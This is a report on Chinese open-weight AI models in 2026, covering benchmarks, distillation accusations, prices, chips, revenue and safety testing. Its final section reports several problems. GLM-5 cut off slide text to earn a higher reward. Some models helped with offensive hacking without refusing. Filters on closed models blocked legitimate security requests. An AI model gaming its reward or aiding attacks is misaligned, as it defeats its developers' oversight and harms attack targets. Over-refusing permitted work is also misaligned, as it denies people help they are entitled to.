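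### Had the Chinese laboratories nearly caught up?

People who think so rely mainly on the general indexes. In April, the best open-weight models scored three to six points below the leading US models on the Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* converts scores on that index into time and finds that the lag fell from almost 10 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2 to 3.5 months by mid-2026. Selective reporting by the developers can't explain the smaller lag, because Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself.

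Kimi K3 is a good case for comparing a developer's claims with independent results. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted K3's wins in Moonshot's own table of 35 benchmarks and found that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. On the independent Artificial Analysis index, K3 still ranked third, but it was behind both models, which reversed its slight lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in Moonshot's table.

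Sceptics reply that good scores on well-known tests don't show that a model is equally good at unfamiliar work. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Distillation from US models could have a similar effect if it transfers answers to common kinds of question better than it transfers the underlying ability.

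Epoch AI also gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. According to Mantell and Stewart, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. These tasks are closer to real use than a benchmark, but each model had only one attempt at each task.

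A model can also catch up on a set of tests just as those tests become less informative. SemiAnalysis compared models on benchmarks from their own period, with the best result set to 100. DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, close to GPT-4o's 95.5. But OpenAI had previewed o1, its first reasoning model, three months earlier, and the older tests captured little of what had changed.

The sceptics' evidence has limits too. A tester who wants to keep questions secret may run a Chinese model through another host instead of sending them to the company that made it. Epoch AI's data, for example, include runs of K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks. If a host has set the model up badly, the score will be too low. Training on public tests also affects US models, and OpenAI found that three of them had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified.

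The sceptics have the stronger case on the models released before the Lunar New Year. On the ECI, K2.5 was nearly six months behind and GLM-5 even further, and K2.5's result on ARC-AGI-2 also supports the sceptics. By December the claim that Chinese laboratories had nearly caught up was much more plausible for general ability, since K3.1 Pro had matched a US model released only two months before K3.1 Pro's weights. The case for a larger gap now rests mostly on cybersecurity, visual reasoning and practical work, where the tests are newer and have produced fewer results.

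## Accusations of distillation from US models

Chinese developers may have stayed within months of their US rivals partly by training on US models' answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this on 12 February 2026, the day MiniMax released M2.5. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The accusations are probably broadly true, but nobody has shown how much the practice improved the models released before the holiday.

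### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher is a commercial model, the developer follows roughly these steps:

1. Collect a large set of questions or tasks.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, along with any reasoning it shows.
3. Filter the answers, for example by discarding code that fails its tests.
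4. Train the student to predict the remaining answers token by token.

In one openly published case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

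The original method, which Google researchers introduced in 2015, gives the student more information. Suppose the teacher gives the next word a 60% chance of being "so", 30% "thus" and 10% "hence". The original method trains the student on all three probabilities, but a customer of a commercial model normally sees only the word in the output. Zhipu could use the teachers' probabilities to restore GLM-5's lost skills because the teachers were saved versions of its own model.

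### When distillation breaks a provider's terms

Developers routinely distil their own models. Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. An open licence can also allow other companies to distil a model. Sequoia Capital reports that the US start-up Thinking Machines used answers from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling.

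OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models under stricter terms. A customer may use Claude to write software, but needs Anthropic's permission to train a competing model on its answers. OpenAI has a similar restriction, with some exceptions. Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory that uses it commercially breaks Anthropic's terms whatever its purpose.

Breaking these terms is a breach of contract, but distillation itself is not illegal. Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, says distillation might count as taking trade secrets if it let a company recreate a competitor's training data.

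### What OpenAI and Anthropic alleged

OpenAI made its accusation in a memo to the US House committee on competition with China. In the passages quoted by ChinaTalk, OpenAI says accounts linked to DeepSeek employees evaded its access restrictions and that employees wrote code to collect outputs for distillation. The passages include no figures. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI called the practice an effort to "free-ride" on US laboratories' work and had raised the issue privately since shortly after R1's release.

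Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| | Exchanges | What the company allegedly collected | Anthropic's stated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data traced to specific researchers |
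| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and use of tools | Request data, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic names neither model. If the new one was Opus 4.6, MiniMax had only a week to use that model's answers before releasing M2.5.

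Anthropic says that it is highly confident about who was responsible and that other companies confirmed some of its findings. But it published no logs or account records, and the only sample prompt it gave is an approximation. Outsiders therefore have to trust its account, although OpenAI and Google have described similar activity on their own services.

Anthropic repeated the charge in September, claiming that three Chinese laboratories had sent millions of their users' queries to Claude to gather training data, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that one distillation case involved its newer Fable or Mythos-class models, which came out after the Lunar New Year.

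### The US agencies' longer list

On 8 September, three US security agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu to the companies accused. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say the Chinese government probably knew about it.

Some details of the accusations don't fit the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1 came out. They also say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but M2 came out about three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. The agencies may have meant later versions of the Chinese models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and M2.1. Even so, the lists are too imprecise to show which data went into which model.

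The evidence also varies between the models released before the holiday. The agencies say Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025, early enough that it could have used the results for Qwen 3.5. They say Zhipu had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, but GPT-5.5 came out after GLM-5. They don't accuse ByteDance of distillation.

### The replies and the sceptics

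DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported Anthropic's February accusation. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu also did not immediately respond to the agencies' advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears". In private talks in July, Chinese officials instead defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to AsiaOne.

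The accusers have a commercial interest in the dispute, because the Chinese companies sell competing models at much lower prices. Anthropic also used its February post to argue for US export controls on chips, which it had long supported. These motives don't make the accusations false, but they are a good reason to want independent evidence.

Sceptics also accuse the US companies of hypocrisy, since they too trained their models on other people's work. Fortune (2026) reports the objection that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' copyright claims. This weakens Anthropic's moral complaint more than its factual claim that distillation occurred. It also raises a fair question about why a model's answers should have more protection than the books used to train it.

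Some of the best public evidence comes from Chinese researchers. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models, according to AsiaOne. This shows that Alibaba, one of the accused companies, has trained models on the output of US models, but not that it did so for Qwen 3.5.

### How Zhipu used US models to choose problems

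Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5*, describes another use of US models, which is easy to mistake for distillation. For reinforcement learning, Zhipu kept problems that GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro could. A US model's success suggested that a hard problem was solvable and that its listed answer was right.

GLM-5 then made its own attempts at each problem, and the training program rewarded the correct ones. In distillation, GLM-5 would have learned to predict every token of GPT-5.2's solutions. Zhipu needed to know only whether those solutions were correct, so GLM-5 still had to find a method itself. Selecting problems this way helped Zhipu avoid wasting computation on impossible or faulty ones. It may still conflict with OpenAI's terms, since Zhipu used the results to develop a competing model.

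Using a US model as a grader, as DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude, falls between the two. The student model learns from its own attempts, but the teacher model's grades determine which attempts count as good.

### How much distillation could explain

The volumes Anthropic alleges for MiniMax and Moonshot are large enough to matter. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that the two companies' exchanges total 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, an open US model that Lambert worked on, used a fine-tuning set of about 20 billion tokens. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to have had any real effect on V4.

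The estimate depends heavily on the length of an exchange, a term Anthropic doesn't define. If an exchange was one step in an agent's task, Claude's reply might have been only 1,000 tokens long. The total would then be about 16 billion tokens, still close to the size of Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set.

Distillation can't replace most of the training described in the developers' reports. A student model still needs pre-training on trillions of tokens. During reinforcement learning, it must learn mainly from its own attempts, and Lambert notes that generating these takes most of the computation. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written in August, Lambert argues that distillation helps mainly in early fine-tuning and matters less as reinforcement learning grows.

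However, a few early examples can have a large effect on later reinforcement learning. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 32 attempts then has only a 3% chance of including a success, and if every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the group. If examples from a teacher model raise the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 81%. Reinforcement learning would then produce most of the improvement, but it might have produced little without the teacher's examples.

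A developer could get such examples from other sources, like human experts or open-weight models, but this could take longer or cost more. Distillation may therefore have saved the accused companies time in building abilities they could have developed themselves.

The benchmark scores don't establish whether the accusations are true. The Chinese models did best against US ones on agent tasks, the kind of skill Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly took from Claude, but both companies also focused their reinforcement learning on agents, which could explain the same result. Doubao 2.0 Pro scored about as well as the other Chinese models, although the agencies did not accuse ByteDance. This suggests that a company can reach that level without large-scale distillation, but ByteDance has far more money and data than a start-up, and the lack of an accusation doesn't prove that it used no US outputs.

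According to AsiaOne, a US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and also cited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner also thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main factor, and the published training methods support this view. Distillation probably gave M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 a useful head start in coding and agent work, but the case that it contributed much to GLM-5 is weaker.

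### What evidence would settle it

Kimi K2.5 and M2.5 are open-weight, so an independent laboratory could test whether their developers trained them on Claude's replies. Anthropic would supply replies it had sent to the accused accounts and new replies from the same version of Claude to the same prompts. The laboratory would then measure how well M2.5, for example, predicts each set. If M2.5 predicted the old replies consistently better, MiniMax probably trained on them.

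A model's style is weaker evidence of distillation. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's outputs. But a model could also learn this from conversations with Claude posted online.

Even proof that MiniMax used Claude's replies would not establish how much they helped. To measure that, MiniMax would have to train two copies of the same pre-trained model, one on Claude's replies and one on examples from a permitted source, then give both the same reinforcement learning and compare them. Training the second copy without replacement examples would exaggerate the importance of Claude's replies, because a company without access to Claude would have found some substitute.

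### The US response up to December

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. According to Fudan University, he promised that the government would share information with US companies, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Lawfare called the promised actions underwhelming.

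The government has been slower to punish the companies. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House held back from restricting exports to DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with China. The title indicates that the proposed grounds were military and intelligence work. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation.

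Most of the practical response has come from the US developers. The September advisory recommends that they look for suspicious use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Toner warns that defences against distillation are likely to flag some legitimate use, so the last measure could harm innocent customers. Anthropic added more safeguards in October.

These defences may be having an effect. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites one unnamed person who blames the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The same person expects the US chip rule that took effect on 19 November to push the release into 2027.

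If that account is right, Zhipu depended on distillation to some extent by late 2026, though this would not show that it relied on it when training GLM-5. The blog Interconnected expects the loss of distillation to be only a temporary setback, which would hurt independent laboratories more than the large technology companies.

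## Prices, chips and demand

The new Chinese models cost far less to use than US models. MiniMax made low prices the focus of its February launch, but in the same week Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30%. Both companies had listed in Hong Kong in January, so their later financial results show how much customers paid.

### Launch prices

Developers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Output costs more because the model generates it one token at a time but can read many input tokens at once. MiniMax sold M2.5 in two versions that differ only in speed. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens.

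| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| M2.5 (50 tokens per second) | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| M2.5-Lightning (100 tokens per second) | 0.30 | 2.40 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| GLM-5 | 1.00 | 3.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.75 | 14.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The GLM-5 prices come from Zhipu's *Pricing* page, the M2.5 prices from MiniMax's launch post, and the Opus 4.6 prices from Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. The others come from price-comparison sites, which are less reliable. The GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6 prices are from JadeGate, and the Kimi K2.5 prices are from a third-party list of Moonshot AI's prices.

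GLM-5 cost 20% as much as Opus 4.6 for input and 13% as much for output. These prices fit a September estimate by UBS analyst Xiong Wei that Chinese developers charge about 10% to 20% of what their foreign competitors do (Lucia, 2026, *Better Models Aren't Enough*). The gap with OpenAI was smaller, since GLM-5's input price was more than half of GPT-5.2's.

### Why the price of a token can mislead

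The cost of completing a task depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as its price per token. If a model priced at $3 per million output tokens uses 50,000 to produce an answer, the answer costs 15 cents, the same as one from a model priced at $15 per million that uses 10,000.

Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) says that GLM-5.3-Flash sells for a tenth of GLM-5.2's price. It also cites Artificial Analysis figures showing that an average task cost $0.045 with Flash and about $0.20 with the main GLM models. The saving per task was therefore nearly four-fifths rather than nine-tenths, probably because Flash used about twice as many tokens.

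For agents, the input price often matters more than the output price, because the scaffold keeps resending the history. Developers usually charge less for recently processed text that they keep in a cache. GLM-5's cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $1. A task's 3.4 million input tokens would cost $3.40 at full price, but about $0.95 if nine-tenths came from the cache.

MiniMax compared costs by task and reported that M2.5 cost 10% as much as Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. M2.5-Lightning's prices are 6% of Opus's for input and just under 10% for output, so if both models had used the same number of tokens, M2.5 should have cost about 7% as much. Either M2.5 used about 50% more tokens than Opus, or caching reduced Opus's costs more.

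### A dollar an hour

MiniMax advertised M2.5 as "intelligence too cheap to meter" and said that running it for an hour at 100 tokens per second costs $1. The output alone comes to

100 × 3,600 = 360,000 tokens

360,000 × $2.40 / 1,000,000 = $0.86

The remaining 14 cents buys about 450,000 input tokens. So MiniMax's figure is right if the model processes about 1.3 input tokens for each output token, as it might when drafting long texts from short instructions.

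Agents read far more than they write. On SWE-bench Verified, M2.5 averaged 3.52 million tokens and 22.8 minutes per task. It could have written at most 137,000 of those tokens, so it read at least about 25 for each one it wrote. An hour of this work uses about 9.3 million tokens and costs between $2.80 and $3.50 without caching. If nine-tenths of the input were cached at the discount Zhipu gives for GLM-5, the hour would cost at most about $1.60.

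The slower version generates 180,000 tokens an hour, which cost $0.22. MiniMax's figure of $0.30 an hour leaves 8 cents for input, enough for about three input tokens per output token. MiniMax also says that $10,000 pays for four copies running all year. At $0.30 an hour, the bill would be $10,512, slightly more than claimed, and agent work would raise it further because it uses more input.

### Why Zhipu raised its price

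Zhipu's price increase for its coding plan took effect immediately but did not apply to existing subscribers (Li and Cash, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*). Zhipu said it needed to accommodate a rapid rise in users. It also raised API prices, from $0.60 per million input tokens for GLM-4.7 to $1 for GLM-5 and $1.40 for GLM-5.1.

Heavy users can make a subscription expensive for the seller. Zhipu's Max coding plan costs $960 for the first year, according to ChinaTalk. If each of a subscriber's tasks used as many tokens as M2.5 did on SWE-bench, with nine-tenths of the input cached, it would cost about $1.40 at GLM-5's API prices. A subscriber who ran more than two tasks a day would use more than $960 worth of tokens in a year.

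Scarce computing capacity could have led Zhipu to raise prices and MiniMax to advertise an efficient model. Zhipu could have gained market share by accepting new subscribers at the old price if it had spare chips. But if its chips were already busy, more subscribers would have slowed the service for everyone, and a higher price was a way to limit their number. MiniMax needed less hardware for the same demand because M2.5 has about a quarter as many active parameters as GLM-5 and so does roughly a quarter of the arithmetic per token.

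But Zhipu had other reasons to charge more. It was losing money, had new shareholders, and had a better model to sell. Its announcement mentioned demand, and the chip shortage is an inference, though later evidence makes it more convincing. By April, Gordon was reporting price increases at Alibaba and Baidu too, and Zhipu's results refer to "persistent global supply constraints on compute".

The contrast between the two companies was also smaller than their announcements suggested. MiniMax's Ultra subscription cost $1,500 a year, more than Zhipu's Max plan, and Moonshot's highest tier cost $1,908. The plans may have allowed different amounts of use, so these prices don't show which was the best value.

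MiniMax halved the price of M3 in June, according to 凤凰网's *MiniMax股价跌破IPO发行价，回吐自1月上市以来全部涨幅* (2026). M4, released in December, costs $0.80 for input and $3.10 for output outside China, according to 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026). M4 has 66 billion active parameters, nearly seven times as many as M2.5, so the price rose by a smaller factor than the computation did between the two models.

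### Running on Chinese chips and training on them

US export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced Nvidia chips, so a developer whose model also works on Chinese chips has more hardware to choose from. Inference is easier to move to Chinese chips than training. One machine with about eight chips can serve a model of GLM-5's size, and a company can add machines one at a time. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data for weeks, and a crash or slow connection can delay all of them. DeepSeek reportedly had this problem with Huawei's chips before V4.

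Zhipu's technical report describes adapting GLM-5 for inference on seven Chinese chip platforms. An AI-generated summary on Caixin's page about the launch also describes "inference adaptation" for chips from Huawei, Moore Threads and Cambricon.

Liyanage (2026), in *Zhipu Leads Rally in Chinese AI Stocks, Surging 30%*, wrote that Zhipu used chips from Huawei and others "to develop the technology", which readers could easily take to mean training. No known primary source supports the claim that Zhipu trained GLM-5 on Huawei chips. Zhipu's results announcement discusses Chinese chips at length, but only for inference, even though training a leading model on them would have been a much greater achievement to report to shareholders.

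The Standard described iFlytek's Spark X2 as trained entirely on Chinese chips. This may be accurate, but confirming it would require a technical report or company filing that identifies the chips, their number and the length of the training run.

Adapting a model to a chip is only the first step, even for inference. Zhipu says GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August, was the first model it served under very heavy traffic using only Chinese chips. In February, GLM-5 probably still depended partly on imported ones. By the time of its results, Zhipu was using more than 100,000 Chinese chips for inference. It says their limited memory made a million-token context especially difficult, but that they had become about as cost-effective as mainstream imported chips for coding.

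Zhipu also says its inference cost per token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year, while its average API price had roughly doubled. If both figures applied to the tokens it sold in the first half, its gross margin on API services would have been about 90%, but the actual margin was 24.6%. Much of the improvement may have come after June, or the 80% may apply only to some of its traffic.

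Similarly, MiniMax's M4 runs on Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Alibaba's Zhenwu M890, but 每日经济新闻 reports that MiniMax did not train it on Chinese chips.

### Who used the models

Gordon reports that by April Chinese models had overtaken US ones on OpenRouter, where Zhipu tested Pony Alpha. This is good evidence that developers were willing to use Chinese models. But OpenRouter makes it easy to switch models, so it probably attracts customers who care about price, and its data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Counting tokens also gives a cheap or free token the same weight as an expensive one.

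Use continued to grow. Pony Alpha processed 40 billion tokens on its first day. In August, Ox Alpha, the test version of GLM-5.3-Flash, processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days on OpenRouter and the coding tool OpenCode, according to Zhipu. That is about 250 times as many per day, though across two services instead of one. Xiong said in September that companies had begun to weigh the cost of AI against its results, which favours cheaper Chinese models for repetitive or low-risk work.

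Traffic figures miss much of the use of open weights. Cursor, a US company that makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 and did not mention this at launch. Users found out, and a co-founder later admitted that leaving it out had been a mistake. Download counts don't measure use well either, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of people, while an automated system may download the same files every day.

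Revenue better measures the monetary value of this usage. The table combines Zhipu's results with those in MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The adjusted loss excludes items such as share-based pay.

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Increase on a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Revenue from APIs and related services | $123 million | $74 million |
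| Gross margin | 26% | 18% |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Adjusted loss | about $292 million | $293 million |

Zhipu and MiniMax each earned more in six months than in the whole of 2025. Zhipu's API revenue was 28 times that of a year earlier, even though it had raised prices. The February models don't account for all of this growth, because Zhipu also released GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 in the same half-year, and MiniMax released M2.7 and M3.

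The growth did not make either company profitable. Both spent more than twice their revenue on research and development, and MiniMax's adjusted loss was more than double that of a year earlier. The company's $1.32 billion in cash and other financial assets would cover losses at that rate for a little over two years.

### Share prices

Zhipu raised HK$4.17 billion ($534 million) when it listed on 8 January. MiniMax listed a day later at HK$165 a share, and the shares more than doubled in price on the first day.

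The holiday releases pushed up shares in Zhipu and MiniMax. Zhipu's rose 29% on 12 February to close at HK$402, according to Lv's *Zhipu’s Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model* (2026). Bloomberg's *Zhipu’s 120% surge in HK highlights China’s new AI market favorites* (2026) reports that they reached HK$492 the next day, up about 120% for the week. MiniMax shares rose about 40% that week, while an index of Hong Kong technology shares barely moved. They rose another 25% on 16 February, according to Bloomberg's *MiniMax shares surge 25% in HK* (2026).

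MiniMax's shares peaked at HK$1,330 in March. Zhipu's peaked at HK$2,980 on 22 June, after the release of GLM-5.2. Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion ($128 billion) that day, Chang and Feng reported in the *South China Morning Post*. That value was about 450 times what Zhipu would earn in a year at its first-half rate, so investors were paying almost entirely for expected growth.

Most of these gains did not last. On 22 October, MiniMax closed at HK$160.70, below its issue price for the first time and 88% below its peak, according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax破发！大模型价格战白热化 双雄回撤均超八成* (2026). Zhipu closed at HK$460.80, about 85% below its peak but still 15% above its close on 12 February.

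凤凰网 attributes the fall in MiniMax's share price to high costs, cheaper models from Chinese rivals, and price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic. Caixin's *MiniMax港股破发 市场为何重估AI模型公司？* (2026) adds that MiniMax had not released a highly capable model in a long time and that technology shares were falling worldwide. Low prices had helped M2.5 stand out in February, but they did little to help MiniMax once its competitors cut theirs.

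MiniMax's shares rose as much as 48% on 4 December, the day after it released M4, according to Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026). Investors were still worried that Chinese developers did not have enough computing power.

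## Safety testing and misuse

The developers published detailed figures on their models' capabilities and costs, but little about the harm the models could cause. MiniMax's model card for M2.5 contains no safety tests, and neither do the main results that Moonshot and Zhipu published for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. Outside testers later found that newer models from Moonshot and Zhipu helped with offensive hacking tasks without refusing. During the holiday, a feminist group reported that people were using ByteDance's Doubao to make pornographic images of women they knew.

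### What the developers tested

Some safety tests measure whether a model could help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack, and others measure whether it refuses to help. Developers can also test whether a model acting as an agent deceives its user or takes harmful actions nobody requested.

CyberGym is the closest thing to a test of dangerous ability in the reports on K2.5 and GLM-5. In this benchmark, an agent receives a general description of a known security flaw in a real open-source project and has to find the flaw. Moonshot AI reports a score of 41.3 for K2.5. *GLM-5* reports 43.2 for Zhipu's model, up from 23.5 for GLM-4.7, and 50.6 for Claude Opus 4.5.

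Both companies present CyberGym as a coding test, although it measures the ability to find flaws, which attackers need as much as defenders do. GLM-5's score was nearly double that of a model Zhipu had released seven weeks earlier. In a safety assessment, such a jump would be a reason to test what else the model could do for an attacker.

The companies' descriptions of reinforcement learning don't mention refusals either. In the general stage of this training, Zhipu rewarded GLM-5 for correctness, emotional intelligence and the quality of its work on each kind of task. Moonshot used grading models to score qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, attractive results and strict obedience to instructions. Both companies could still have used fine-tuning to teach their models to refuse harmful requests.

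CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the predecessor to K2.5, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Censorship is different from refusing to help with an attack, so this finding is weak evidence of how K2.5 handles dangerous requests.

Zhipu and Moonshot disclosed some bad behaviour by their agents during training, which both companies treated as a training problem to fix. The slide-making version of GLM-5 cut off text to earn a higher reward, and Moonshot had to discourage K2.5 from creating pointless subagents.

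None of this shows what ByteDance and Alibaba tested before they released Doubao 2.0 and Qwen 3.5. ByteDance does acknowledge in its model card that invented facts are a critical weakness. Any of the five companies may have run safety tests that it did not publish.

### How US developers compare

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a system card, where US developers usually report safety tests alongside benchmark scores. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, provides a broader comparison by having outside reviewers grade companies on their safety practices.

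The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published two months before the holiday releases, found that Zhipu had begun to share more about how it assesses risks. The reviewers also praised practices that Chinese law requires, including content labels and incident reports. But they criticised the whole industry, including the US leaders, for neglecting important risks and using external reviewers who were not truly independent.

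The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more varied outside testers. The full report calls Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers.

The nine companies in that index did not include Moonshot, MiniMax or ByteDance. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not complete the institute's survey, and neither did the US company xAI or France's Mistral. The grades are based largely on public information, so they can underrate a company that tests its models but keeps the results private.

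Safety testing is weak outside China too. AI News, summarising Stanford University's 2026 report on the state of AI, says the gap between what models can do and how rigorously they are tested for harm has widened.

### What outside testers found

Chinese organisations also test for catastrophic risks. On 15 February, the first day of the holiday, the Shanghai AI Laboratory updated its assessment of frontier models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined risks including cyberattacks, persuasion, deception and models that copy themselves.

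Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, monitors these risks continuously. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes its platform, which tracks models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, meaning that people could no longer direct or stop an AI system. It uses the same tests every quarter, so trends can be followed over time. This is not possible with developers' own reports because each company chooses its own tests.

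Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter of 2026, when the holiday models came out, but that there was no progress on loss of control. This is an overall trend and doesn't show how GLM-5 or K2.5 performed. In August, Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in method could account for part of the rise.

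The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a successor to GLM-5, on tasks in offensive hacking and biology that could serve harmful purposes. The model refused none of them, although it was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability.

The British and US government institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but far behind the best US models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks or writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

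These results don't prove that GLM-5 and K2.5 behaved the same way in February. But it seems unlikely that Zhipu and Moonshot gave those earlier models strong safeguards against hacking and then weakened or dropped them within six months.

A model that refuses more requests is not necessarily safe either. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It sent each prompt once and did not try again after a refusal. The centre calls this close to the easiest test a model could face and treats its figures as lower bounds, because a real user would keep trying.

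### What open weights change

A company that runs its own model can filter requests and replies, block abusive customers, or replace the model with a safer version. Once it publishes the weights, other people can run the model without these protections. They can also change the weights so that the model stops refusing harmful requests.

*CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of both legitimate and harmful security work, recorded 5,614 refusals by closed models. In 5,586 of them, or 99.5%, the provider's filter stopped the request or the provider switched to another model. The model itself refused in the other 28 cases.

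Without filters, the closed models might still have refused some of the other requests. A filter often acts before the model has a chance to refuse, as it did in 863 of GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals. Claude Opus 4.8, however, used an average of about 247,000 tokens before the filter stopped it. It never refused in that time, so it would probably have continued without the filter.

In one of the benchmark's settings, the three open-weight models, including one from DeepSeek, had the highest threat scores (59.3% to 63.6%) and the highest scores for legitimate work. Claude Opus 5.5 complied with only 37.6% of the safe requests in that setting. The filters that make closed models harder to misuse can therefore also prevent security professionals from doing their jobs.

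The harm from removing a model's refusals depends on what the model knows. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss family of open-weight models, tested this before a release. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that versions without refusals wrote realistic-looking instructions for weapons such as explosives, but none were complete enough to build a weapon at home, and none added information that wasn't already on the web.

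The Apertus developers didn't test for risks from biological and nuclear weapons, partly because they considered them a minor concern for a medium-sized model. They say such tests are important for frontier models. GLM-5 and K2.5 were among the most capable open-weight models of their time, so the reassuring result for Apertus can't be applied to them.

A developer also can't recall a model after publishing it. Hugging Face's page for M2.5 shows 605,261 downloads in one month, and MiniMax can't delete or correct any of those copies. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a year later, the old version will still be available. The models' size offers some protection because few individuals own the hardware to run GLM-5, but anyone can rent that hardware.

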